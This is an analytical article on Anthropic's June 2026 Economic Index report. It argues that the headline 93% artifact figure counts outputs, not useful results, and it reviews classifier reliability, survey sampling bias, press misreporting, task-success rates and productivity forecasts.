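# Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report and its finding that 93% of Claude conversations produce an output

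## What is the report, and whose experience does it record?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets about how people use Claude, the AI model developed and sold by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic launched the series on 10 February 2025 to track AI's effects on labour markets and the wider economy, starting with millions of anonymised conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Research* page lists the March 2026 edition as the fifth, so the June 2026 edition is the sixth. It came out on 26 June, the date shown on Anthropic's online dashboard for the Index and the day press coverage began. News reports focused mainly on the finding that 93% of conversations produced an output.

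Anthropic sells Claude in several forms, and the report's figures cover different combinations of them. Claude.ai is the chat product, where a person types questions and reads replies. Cowork carries out longer office tasks for a user. Claude Code is a coding agent that writes and runs software with fewer human turns than chat. Other companies' programs use Claude through an application programming interface, or API, and Anthropic calls the access it sells directly the "1P API" (for first-party). Anthropic (2026) described the January edition's Claude.ai data as covering consumer use and its 1P API data as covering mostly business use. In the June edition, "Claude conversations" means chat and Cowork together, so findings about them, including the 93%, exclude Claude Code and the API. The survey findings include Claude Code.

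The report draws on records of what people typed and what Claude produced, and on a survey of what some of those people think about AI and their work. The survey counts each person once, but the usage data count conversations, so someone who opens forty in a day has forty times the weight of someone who opens one.

### The usage data

Each earlier edition drew on a seven-day sample of conversations, but for the June edition Anthropic sampled conversations every day in April and May 2026, often enough to show hourly patterns. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and people asked for recipes most often around 6 p.m. These patterns are unsurprising, which suggests that the labels on the conversations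 are not badly wrong.

Claude assigns those labels. In the Economic Index, a classifier is Claude answering a fixed question about each conversation so that software can count the answers. Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, does this at scale. When Anthropic introduced the tool, it compared it to Google Trends because it shows what many people are doing without showing what any one of them wrote.

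Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the method. A researcher writes a set of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers every question for each one. The software tallies the answers to questions that have fixed options or ask for a number. The split of conversations into work, personal use and coursework comes from such a tally.

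Open-ended questions require more steps. Claude writes a one-sentence summary of each conversation, and the system converts the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that place sentences of similar meaning close together. K-means, a standard algorithm, then divides them into groups, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The system merges or drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. The researcher receives the descriptions and counts without the conversations themselves.

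This protects users but also removes the most obvious way to check the work. Describing a pilot in which outside researchers used the tool, Anthropic (2026) conceded that results are sensitive to how a question is worded, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Its own staff deal with this by rewriting their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do that, so they first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic discarded all the results of one question from a group at the University of Oxford because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had spoiled them.

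The report relies on classifiers, which can make errors when a question requires an answer for every conversation. Claude will supply an answer even if the conversation contains nothing to base it on. Anthropic illustrates this with an imaginary question about users' attitudes to running. If a user asks for book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they dislike running because reading is sedentary. An effective remedy is to include "not applicable" as an answer or filter out irrelevant conversations first.

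When Anthropic first validated the tool, roughly 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of the group they had been placed in. That figure applies only to questions about a conversation's topic. The original validation did not test questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and Anthropic warns against quoting the accuracy figures to support results from such questions. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026 covered several topics, but the tool still puts each of them in a single group. For measuring how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories over open-ended groups, because two runs on the same data will produce different groups.

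The recipe and tax figures are the most reliable, because it is easy to tell whether a conversation is about tax, and the pattern can be checked against the calendar. Many of the June report's interesting findings depend on harder questions, especially how people share a task with Claude.

### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic counts a conversation as automation when a person asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. Two patterns qualify. In a "directive" conversation, the person gives an instruction and takes the result, as in the report's example, "translate this document". In a "feedback loop", the person comes back with corrections, for example by asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual.

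The email example counts as automation because Claude does all of the editing and the person only reacts to it, even though the person returns and steers. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*, January edition (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), classes a conversation as the other mode, augmentation, when the user learns something, works through a task with Claude, or gets feedback on their own work. Writing the email and asking Claude whether it sounds rude is augmentation, as is drafting it with Claude paragraph by paragraph and arguing over the opening.

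A feedback loop can be hard to distinguish from drafting together. A person might begin with "make it more casual" and end up rewriting half the message, but the classifier has to assign the whole conversation to one category. In such a case there is no single correct category, so the choice depends on a convention, which can be more or less sensible.

Anthropic uses these labels to compute each survey respondent's automation share, the fraction of that person's sampled sessions that count as automation. The share doesn't measure how much someone uses Claude. Someone who used Claude several hundred times and automated 12 of the 20 sessions Anthropic sampled has a share of 60%, and so does someone who used it five times and automated three of those sessions. Task size doesn't affect the share either, since a one-line translation and an afternoon of programming each count as one session.

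The measure is also noisy because there are so few sessions per person. The standard error of a share *p* over *n* independent sessions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For someone whose true share is half, that is about 22 percentage points with five sessions and 11 with twenty. Averaged over thousands of people, such errors tend to flatten real patterns and do not create false ones. If automation share rises with some attitude, the true relationship is probably a little steeper than the measured one, and if the measured line is flat, noise is one possible reason.

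### The survey

Anthropic (2026) announced the Economic Index Survey on 22 April 2026. Each month, Anthropic invites a small, randomly selected group of people who have had a personal Claude account for at least two weeks, through a banner on Claude.ai or in the Cowork desktop app, or by email if they use Claude mainly on a phone. Those who accept answer questions from Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that runs on Claude. The questions cover their work and how it has changed, what they expect over the next year, and what they hope an economy shaped by AI will look like in ten years. Some questions have fixed answers. For example, respondents choose among five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all" for the share of their work tasks that AI could do entirely on its own. Other questions are open-ended, and a classifier sorts the replies by theme.

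Anthropic had already interviewed a far larger group of Claude users in December 2025. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that people in jobs more exposed to AI, and people early in their careers, worried more about displacement. The June report adds a link between people's answers and their behaviour. Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their interview responses with aggregated summaries of their Claude usage. For the June report, it matched answers to usage between mid-May and early June 2026. It drew up to 20 sessions at random for each respondent, across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, so that the mix would resemble the person's ordinary use. It then excluded everyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people. The report's findings on attitudes come from this linked sample.

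Linking survey answers to usage data improves on asking people how they use AI, since people often misreport their own habits. But people who answered in the survey's first weeks did so before the usage that Anthropic matched to their answers. The June report also offers only one snapshot of each person. It can show that people who delegate more hold different views from people who delegate less, but it cannot follow anyone from before they started delegating to after. The monthly rotation of the sample will help track changes in opinion among Claude users as a whole, not in individuals.

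### Who is in the sample

About 30% of respondents work in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment. Another 23% are managers, compared with 7% of US workers. Few are drivers, kitchen staff or construction workers. The US benchmark is imperfect because the survey covers many countries, but no plausible adjustment for that would close the more than sevenfold gap in computing.

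The computing figure is close to the same occupations' share of Claude usage, so the survey seems to have inherited that skew from Claude's users. Managers, however, make up 23% of respondents, while management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Respondents state their own occupation, but in the usage data Anthropic maps the task in each conversation to the occupation that typically performs it. A manager who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula is therefore counted under a different occupation in the usage data. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that managers use Claude for work other than managing, which seems right. The gap also shows that the occupations in the usage chapters don't reliably describe who was using Claude.

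Women are 12% of the linked sample, fewer than 1,200 people. That may reflect who uses Claude, who answered the survey or who passed the five-session filter. The imbalance matters because averages over the sample mostly reflect men, who hand over more of their work to Claude. Even after Anthropic accounts for occupation, women's automation share is 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, and their share of sessions in Claude Code is 6.3 points lower. Women also spend more active time in chat.

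Anthropic says that the survey does not represent the general population, and in July 2026 it repeated that the Index reflects patterns in Claude usage, not the labour market as a whole. It is harder to tell which way the sample leans. Anthropic invited people at random, which rules out some of the worst problems of online polls that anyone with a strong opinion can join, but only the invitations were random.

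Anthropic offers its interviewing tool on the Free, Pro and Max plans but not on its commercial products, so the sample leaves out people whose only access to Claude is through an employer's business account. People who tried Claude and gave up are unlikely to see the banner inviting them, and people who never tried it have no account to invite. In *AI Use*, an article about the December 2025 interviews for the German technology site heise, Kirchner noted that surveying only AI users introduces some bias, visible in respondents seeing more advantages than disadvantages, but that such people do at least know what they are talking about. Both remarks apply here. Claude's users are the right people to ask whether it speeds up a task. They are an odd group to rely on about job security, because the sample excludes people with relevant experience, such as a translator who has lost clients to AI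 and refuses to use it.

The person then had to answer. The main text of the June report gives neither a response rate nor the number of people Anthropic invited, which is a serious omission. If, for illustration, one invited person in ten replied and 80% of those reported some benefit, then 8% of everyone invited reported it. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, depending on how the others would have answered. Either extreme is implausible, but the large number of answers, 9,700, does not narrow the range.

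The direction of the bias from non-response is less certain than that of the bias from leaving out non-users. People who agree to an interview with Claude about AI and their work probably like Claude more than most users do, and a banner inside the product is more likely to reach people who use it often. Some may also soften their complaints because the company that makes Claude is asking. But people who fear for their jobs have a reason to speak up. The answers probably lean moderately towards enthusiasm, though this is only a guess.

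Finally, the respondent had to have at least five sessions between mid-May and early June. Anthropic had a good statistical reason for this rule, since an automation share computed from two sessions would be close to meaningless. But the rule excludes occasional users, who presumably get the least out of Claude, and anyone who answered the survey and then stopped using Claude regularly. This fairly clearly biases the sample toward people who use Claude more and get more out of it. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this bias. Respondents put the share of their work that AI can do higher than the usage data for their occupations would suggest, and one explanation Anthropic gives is that the survey disproportionately reaches people who use AI more.

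The report's averages, drawn from 9,700 people, probably overstate the benefits that workers in general, and even Claude users in general, would report. Comparisons between groups within the sample are safer, because a bias that affects every group equally cancels out. But the bias may differ between groups. For example, people who hand whole tasks to Claude and get bad results might tend to stop using it, while equally disappointed people who use it as a tutor might keep using it occasionally. The remaining delegators would then make delegation look more satisfying than it is, and a one-time survey of current users wouldn't reveal this.

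## What does the 93% figure count?

For the June edition, Anthropic added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced, and it found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic calls this output an "artifact" and defines it as the primary thing Claude produces in a conversation, such as a document, an explanation, a piece of code or an academic paper. Claude also has a feature called artifacts, which opens documents and code in a panel beside the chat. The report uses the word much more broadly, so a paragraph of explanation in the chat window counts as much as a finished slide deck.

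The classifier sorts artifacts into more than 30 types. Explanations are the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. In Anthropic's broader grouping, conversational outputs, which include explanations and guidance, make up about a third of conversations. Written deliverables such as documents and presentations make up another third, and code and technical work, from short scripts to whole apps, makes up about a sixth. Subtracting these groups from the 93% leaves roughly a tenth of conversations, which produced some other kind of artifact.

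The main text of Anthropic's report does not describe the 7% of conversations without an artifact. The day after publication, the Tunisian technology site Noqta described them as "exploratory or conversational with no concrete deliverable". But that description also fits many conversations in the 93%, because Anthropic counts an explanation as an artifact.

### Why 93% is not a success rate

Suppose an employee in the United States asks Claude whether she can deduct the cost of her home office from her federal income tax. Claude wrongly replies that she can if she uses the room only for work. Self-employed people can take that deduction, but federal law has denied it to almost all employees since 2018. The employee then puts the deduction on her tax return. The conversation's primary output is an explanation, so it counts towards both the 93% and the 17% for explanations. It would count in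 the same way if Claude had answered correctly, or if the employee had spotted the mistake and left annoyed.

The definition doesn't require the answer to be correct or the person to use it. The classifier could rarely determine either anyway, because most of what people do with an answer happens after the transcript ends.

Failed attempts can even add to the count. If someone needs four separate conversations to get a cover letter they like, all four count as producing an artifact, but only one produced a useful letter. A conversation can also help without producing anything, as when Claude asks a programmer for the exact error message and the programmer sees the problem while copying it out. A classifier could reasonably find no artifact in that conversation. The share of useful conversations could therefore, in principle, be higher than 93%. It is far more likely to be lower, but we can't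 tell from the figure how much lower.

The 93% figure is also a poor measure of progress, because it would have been the same if every wrong explanation Claude gave in April and May had been right.

Anthropic has used two checks that come closer to measuring usefulness, but the 93% figure includes neither. Task success, one of the measures Anthropic (2026) introduced in January, is Claude's own judgment of whether it completed the task. In a separate study of coding sessions, Anthropic counted a session as successful only if there was verifiable evidence, such as passing tests.

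### How "artifact" became "useful outcome"

Anthropic encouraged a generous reading of the figure when it introduced the chapter on artifacts as being about the "concrete outputs that people take away" from Claude. An explanation is not very concrete, and the classifier cannot detect what anyone took away. The main text never calls the outputs useful, a word the press introduced in several small steps.

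Two Indian newspapers took their accounts from a news agency story, IANS's *93 pc of AI conversations produce tangible outcomes* (2026), published on 29 June, three days after the report. IANS used "outcomes" in the headline, but wrote in the story itself that 93% of conversations had produced "tangible outputs ranging from explanations and documents to apps, scripts, and fixes". People who evaluate public programmes distinguish between the two terms. In a vaccination campaign, for example, the output is the number of doses given and the outcome is the number of people who stay healthy.

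Each newspaper changed the wording again. Telangana Today's headline, *93 pc of AI conversations produce tangible results, says Anthropic report* (2026), changed outcomes to "results". The summary at the top of Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains, Learning Benefits* (2026) had 93% of conversations "producing useful outcomes", though the word "useful" doesn't appear in the agency text below it. Going by the timestamps, the change from "tangible outputs" to "useful outcomes" took about an hour and a half.

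It is unclear where the phrase "tangible outputs" came from. IANS put it in quotation marks, which implies that it is Anthropic's, but it does not appear in the main text of the report. Anthropic may have used it in a summary elsewhere. On the day of publication, Anthropic (2026) posted on X about optimistic delegators, making much the same point as another sentence that IANS quotes, but in different words.

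The agency may also have put a paraphrase of the report in quotation marks. IANS quotes Anthropic on "chat and Cowork3 personal-use conversations", but Anthropic has no product called Cowork3. The 3 is a footnote number from the report's web page, where the sentence has the same figures but different wording. Someone evidently copied the sentence from that page and rephrased it, so "tangible outputs" could also be a paraphrase.

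IANS also put the daily peak in requests for news at around 6 a.m., whereas Anthropic put it at 7 a.m. IANS probably made a mistake, since there is little sign that Anthropic later revised the report. Noqta had already given 7 a.m. on 27 June, two days before the IANS story, and copies of the report from July and November have the same time.

IANS made a more serious error about the size of the study. It wrote that Anthropic had analysed "9,700 Claude user interactions", and Telangana Today repeated this in its own summary. The 9,700 figure is the approximate number of people in the linked survey sample. Anthropic used between five and 20 sessions for each of them, so even the survey chapter draws on roughly 48,500 to 194,000 sessions. The 93% comes from a different source, the daily samples of chat and Cowork conversations. Someone who read only the agency story would reasonably conclude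 that about 9,000 of 9,700 conversations had produced something tangible, but Anthropic never made such a count.

The headlines also overextended the finding to "AI conversations" in general. Anthropic has no data on what people get from ChatGPT or Gemini, and the 93% does not cover all use of Claude.

### How reliable is the classifier?

In the main text, Anthropic gives no error rate for the new classifier and doesn't compare its labels with those of human readers. The 3% error rate from the original validation of Anthropic Insights applies only to topics, so the artifact labels can be judged only on indirect evidence.

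Some of that evidence is reassuring. Naming the kind of thing a conversation produced is a fairly easy task, much closer to naming its topic than to judging the user's mood. The labels are also related to the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), which software counts without relying on Claude's judgment. Random labels would not produce the gap found among work conversations, where those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while those that produce an explanation typically use about a fifth as many.

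Claude's judgment of whether a conversation produced any artifact is more doubtful. Claude tends to supply an answer even when a conversation gives no basis for one, so it could count a passing remark as an explanation. The question presumably allowed "none" as an answer, since 7% of conversations were classified as having no artifact, and that removes the worst of the problem.

The loose definition of an artifact affects the meaning of the 93% far more than the classifier's mistakes do. Suppose the classifier catches every real artifact but also reports one in a fraction *f* of the conversations that have none. If the true share of conversations with an artifact is *t*, the measured share is *t* + (1 − *t*)*f*. If *f* is one tenth, a measured 93% implies a true share of about 92%. Even if *f* is one half, which would make the classifier very bad, the true share is 86%. Either way, most conversations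 produce something, as one would expect when people open Claude to ask for things.

Mistakes matter more for the individual types. Anthropic's list has separate entries for explanations, guidance, recommendations and Q&As. If someone asks how to rescue a burnt saucepan and Claude recommends baking soda and explains why it works, the output could be classified as any of the four. A small change in the definitions could move several percentage points from one type to another even if people used Claude in the same way, so the two-point lead of explanations over documents means little. The broad groups are more reliable because many of these confusions, such as the one between an explanation and guidance, are between types in the same group.

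The classifier also assigns each conversation only one primary output. If Claude explains a clause in a lease and then drafts a letter to the landlord, the conversation counts once, as either an explanation or a letter. The percentage for each output type therefore measures how often it was the main result and understates how often Claude produced it.

### The outside-researcher pilot

The best public evidence on how such classifiers go wrong comes from the pilot in which outsiders used Anthropic's tool. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 26 August 2026) describes work with three groups. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University studied how people divide work with Claude, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied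 how much time coding agents save. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, the same months as the June report. Anthropic believes that no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data.

The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them on its own servers. The contracts let Anthropic review the results only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information and information that might help people break its usage policies. The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. They had about 60 days to analyse their data before they shared drafts. Anthropic asked them to correct some of their descriptions of its methods.

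These terms are better than researchers usually get for company data. But the groups had more independence in their conclusions than in their data. Anthropic paid for the runs, chose partners it already knew and trusted, and made the final decision on which results to release. Its staff read every group description before passing it on. In each study they altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the descriptions, affecting 3% to 4.3% of conversations, in addition to the question Anthropic dropped from the Oxford study. Anthropic released most descriptions of people breaking its rules, but it held back those that showed how users had got around its safeguards, which is a defensible choice.

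Privacy also limited which conversations could be studied. Anthropic included only people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, and for the METR study only those who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. This left out conversations on business accounts, where much of the economically important use presumably takes place. Before release, Anthropic also asked specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify a user from the results, giving them two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They failed, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic now plans a large increase in the minimum number of users that a group must contain, which will protect people better but make rare uses of Claude harder to see.

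The main lesson for the 93% figure is that results depend heavily on how a question is worded. The outside groups could not refine their questions on real Claude conversations, as Anthropic's own staff do, because every round would have required another privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat conversations, which are more casual and creative than what people bring to Claude. Failed questions were then hard to spot, because even a badly worded question produces a neat table of plausible categories and percentages.

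Category names can also mislead. According to Anthropic, Claude tends to describe minor faults in severe language, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence". This is partly because Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to be explicit about harm when it names a group.

The artifact classifier avoids some of these problems. It uses a fixed list of types, as Anthropic recommends, and Anthropic's staff could revise it without a time limit. But none of the three outside groups studied artifacts, so the pilot did not test the 93% figure.

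Anthropic could test the classifier without much difficulty. It could apply the classifier to a few hundred WildChat conversations, ask several people to label the same ones, and publish how often they agreed. It could then reword the question and run it again on Claude conversations to see how much the percentages changed. WildChat would help little with the office documents people make in Cowork, but the labels would at least show whether people can tell an explanation from guidance. METR ran a similar check for its own study, comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of software developers.

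### Why count outputs at all?

Counting outputs can be useful even though it ignores their quality. Earlier editions of the Index classified conversations mainly by task, which shows what sort of job a request resembles but not what the person received. A question about a database might produce two paragraphs of advice or a query the person can run immediately, and an economist would want to know which.

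Anthropic also has a practical reason to look at outputs. A year before the June report, people mostly used Claude by conversing with it, and the transcript showed fairly well what was going on. In longer tasks, a person may write one instruction and leave Claude to work, so there is much less human text to classify, and the finished product is often the best evidence of what the person wanted.

Another advantage of counting types of output is that anyone with the transcript could check whether it contains a translation or a spreadsheet formula. Classifying conversations, however skillfully, can't show whether the translation was useful, because that depends on what happened when somebody else read it. It makes sense for Anthropic to record outputs carefully, as long as nobody mistakes the count for a measure of usefulness.

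Noqta made that mistake when it wrote that Anthropic considers the production of artifacts "a more meaningful proxy for economic value" than a count of conversations or tokens. Anthropic made the much weaker claim that artifacts make Claude's work "more legible" and show some intuitive patterns. A plain count of artifacts would be a strange measure of value, because it gives a pancake recipe the same weight as a working app. National statisticians can add haircuts to houses because both have prices.

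The mix of outputs is therefore much more informative than the total. Hardly any conclusion about the economy would change if the total had been 88% or 97%. But if the share of conversations that end in an app or a finished report doubled over the next year while the share that end in explanations halved, that would be evidence that people had started to use Claude for a different kind of work. The June report introduced the classifier, so there are no earlier figures to compare, and a trend will show only if Anthropic keeps its definitions fixed in later editions.

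## How often does Claude do what it was asked?

For the January edition, Appel and colleagues measured task success by having Claude assess whether it had completed the task in a million Claude.ai conversations and a million first-party API records from 13 to 20 November 2025. Anthropic says most people were using Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the time. Claude judged 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API records successful.

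Sonnet 4.5 also classified the conversations, so in most cases it was grading its own work. This matters most for factual mistakes. If Sonnet 4.5 had learned the wrong rule about home-office deductions, it would give a user the wrong answer and then probably grade that answer as a success. It can also mistake a success for a failure, because someone who gets what they need halfway through and closes the window leaves a transcript that looks unfinished.

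Anthropic compared several versions of each classifier with a researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations, whose users had given staff permission to read them by sending feedback. For task success, a simple question matched the human ratings better than a detailed one. Anthropic describes its new measures as "directionally accurate" and warns against taking any of them as exact. So if Claude finds more success in one kind of task than another, the difference is probably real, but the true overall rate could easily be several points away from 67%.

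The gap between chat and the API partly reflects how Anthropic collects the data. A Claude.ai transcript contains the whole conversation, including any corrections, while an API record contains one prompt and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. If a program calls Claude five times to fix a bug, the first four replies may look like failures even though the fifth fixes it. Anthropic suggests another reason, which is that people in a chat can clarify what they meant and correct Claude when it goes wrong. Both explanations are plausible, but single prompts and replies aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

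### Success on harder tasks

Claude judged that it had succeeded in 78% of conversations about managing everyday life, but in only 61% of those about developing software. To study difficulty more generally, Anthropic matched conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what workers in each occupation do. It then compared success with Claude's estimates of how much schooling a person would need to understand the prompt and how long the task would take a person working alone.

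Claude's success rate on Claude.ai varied little with the education a task required, from 70% for tasks that needed less than a high school education to 66% for college-level ones. Task length mattered more, at least on the API, where success fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai the decline was so gradual that Anthropic had to extend the line to about 19 hours to reach 50%, and such a long extrapolation deserves little weight.

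Anthropic compared these figures with METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time. METR had put it at 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released just after the sample period. But METR gives every model the same tasks, while Claude's users choose their own. People tend not to bring Claude work they expect it to get wrong, which raises the observed success rate. When a better model comes out, they may bring it harder work, which would lower the rate again. So the success rate could stay at 67% for years even if the models improved a great deal.

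### How failures shrank the productivity forecast

Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI like Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. In January it recalculated the figure to allow for tasks Claude fails at.

The calculation starts with two of Claude's estimates for each task: *a*, the time a person would need alone, and *c*, the time the person needs with Claude. The gain from the task is the logarithm of the speed-up, ln(*a*/*c*). Anthropic weights each gain by *w*, the task's share of all wages, and adds them up:

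total gain = Σ *w* × ln(*a*/*c*)

This follows Hulten's theorem, the standard result in economics that a productivity gain in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity in proportion to that activity's size. Tasks without a measured speed-up add nothing to the total. Anthropic gets the 1.8 points by assuming that the total arrives over ten years, along with the extra investment that higher productivity attracts.

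In that version Claude's work always succeeds. The revised version multiplies each task's gain by *s*, its success rate:

adjusted gain = Σ *w* × *s* × ln(*a*/*c*)

The forecast productivity gain falls to 1.2 points a year with the Claude.ai data and 1.0 with the API data. Anthropic describes this as roughly halving the gains, which is fair for the API, where the cut is 44%. For Claude.ai the cut is a third, as expected when about a third of conversations fail. Even one extra point a year would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

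The adjustment is probably too small. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with Claude, a ninefold speed-up. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. Multiplying it by a success rate of 67% gives about 1.47, the logarithm of 4.4, so the revised forecast uses a 4.4-fold speed-up. But if someone tries Claude on 100 such tasks and has to redo the 33 failures by hand, the work takes 100 × 10 + 33 × 90 = 3,970 minutes. It would have taken 9,000 minutes without Claude, so the actual speed-up is only about 2.3-fold.

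Anthropic's method instead fits work in which each task has many parts and the worker uses Claude only for the parts it does well. Experienced users may come close to this, but they have to learn which parts those are and notice when Claude fails. But a failed attempt can still leave a usable first draft, which the 100-task example ignores because it treats each task as either a success or worthless.

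The choice of which tasks to count matters at least as much as failures. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. It chose that cut-off because the result matched the 1.8 points from an earlier, smaller sample. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year.

The other assumption is about bottlenecks. A teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. Anthropic represents this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily workers can shift effort between tasks. The 1.8-point forecast uses an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, where slow tasks hold back the rest of the job, the forecast is 0.7 to 0.9 points before accounting for failures and 0.6 to 0.8 after. At 1.5, where workers can concentrate on whatever Claude speeds up most, it is 2.2 to 2.6 points before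 accounting for failures. Because the range is so wide, the exercise is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting growth.

Anthropic also used success rates to estimate how much of a job Claude can do. Claude.ai conversations covered only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers, but one of those was reading and entering data, which takes up most of their day and which Claude usually does successfully. By this estimate, data entry was among the jobs Claude could do the most of. The estimate for microbiologists was lower than their task coverage alone would suggest, because Claude covered half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

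### Newer success rates

The November 2025 rates are now a year old and describe models that Anthropic has since replaced. The main text of the June report (Anthropic, 2026) gives no success rate to compare with the artifact count. The March edition, which covers 5 to 12 February 2026, has more recent data for chat. Business Data Solutions' summary of that edition, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), gives success rates of 66.7% for people who had joined within the previous six months and 73.1% for everyone else. The overall rate must lie between these, so it was probably a little higher than in November.

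Even that small rise may not mean that Claude improved. Personal use grew from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between the two samples, partly because new users asked about things like sports results. Answering such questions is easier than debugging software.

Later figures for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier first decides whether the person succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. Under a stricter test, a session counts as a "verified" success only if it also contains hard evidence, such as software tests that pass, a saved code change that matches the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. The study leaves out sessions with no clear goal, about 8% of the total.

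The two measures give very different results. Among people whom Claude rated as at least intermediate in the subject of their task, 28% to 33% of sessions were verified successes, but 91% to 92% were at least partly successful. For novices, the figures were 15% and 77%. The share of sessions in which Claude fully did the job presumably lies somewhere between the two measures, because the strict one misses people who got what they wanted but left without running a test or saying thanks, and the loose one includes sessions that achieved only part of what the person wanted. Neither measure is directly comparable with the 67% for chat.

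Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, which need not include programming. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a Python script must enforce counts as an expert. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%. The difference by expertise was larger when something went wrong, with novices giving up without any code in 19% of those sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Success rates rose over the seven months for both software workers and others, though the study's main text doesn't give the size of the increase.

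### Do people get better at using Claude?

In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had used Claude for at least six months had "a 10% higher success rate in their conversations". The 10% is a relative difference. Business Data Solutions gives success rates of 73.1% for these users and 66.7% for others, a gap of 6.4 percentage points, which makes the first rate just under 10% higher than the second. Anthropic's regressions also rule out a gap of 10 percentage points, since even the simplest puts it at about 5.

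That first regression compared the two groups without adjusting for anything. The second compared people only with others doing the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a specific company, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. So part of the original gap arose because longer-term users brought tasks that were more likely to succeed. When Anthropic also accounted for the Claude model, the country, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, the gap rose slightly to about 4 points. Anthropic notes that defining a long-term user differently gave similar results.

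The longer-term users were also less likely to give Claude an instruction and just take the result, doing so in 29.4% of conversations, compared with 38.1% for newer users. They were more likely to refine work with Claude, to ask it to check something they had written, and to use it to learn. They used Claude more for work, and their prompts took more education to understand. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users would automate more, but it acknowledged that these results indicate the opposite.

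Long-term users may succeed more often because they have learned to use Claude by working with it more closely, or because less successful users quit. The data fit both explanations about equally well. Suppose nobody improves, half of all new users succeed 73% of the time and the other half 60%, and everyone in the second half quits within six months. New users would then average 66.5% and long-term users 73%, almost exactly the gap in the data. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample cannot include people who have left. Early users may also have been more technical from the start, and many of the newest had just arrived after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements.

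Controlling for the task does not solve this, because one person can describe the same task better than another. Following the same people from their first week would be a much better test. Anthropic says it will be able to separate these explanations more clearly over time.

### Artifacts and successes in 100 conversations

About 93% of chat and Cowork conversations from April and May 2026 produced an artifact. Claude judged that it had completed the task in about 67% of Claude.ai conversations from November 2025. Producing an artifact is a weaker test than completing the task, and the difference between the two figures roughly indicates how much weaker.

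Multiplying the 93% and 67% figures to get 62 "successful artifacts" per 100 conversations would be a mistake. The figures come from different months, models and mixes of products, as only the later sample includes Cowork. Even if both described the same 100 conversations, the 67% is a share of all conversations, so it already includes any that succeeded without producing an artifact. Between 60 and 67 conversations would then have both an artifact and a success, and between 26 and 33 would have an artifact but no success. The real number with both in spring 2026 is unknown. Anthropic could find it by running both classifiers on the same conversations, and publishing that overlap would be far more useful than publishing the 93% alone.

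### What users do with the answers

How serious a failure is depends on what people use Claude for. In its pilot study, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab (SALT Lab) found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

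More reassuringly, Anthropic also found that in nearly three-quarters of conversations the person set the direction and Claude assisted. People usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word. Anthropic describes friction, such as a misunderstood request, as common but often productive, because seeing a wrong attempt helped people work out what they wanted and explain it better. A conversation can therefore succeed after several failures, which fits the higher success rate in chat than on the API.

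These findings also rest on Claude's judgments, so they are not an independent check. Adapting an answer protects people from its errors less than it might seem, because someone can rewrite a letter to their landlord in their own words and leave the legal mistake in it.

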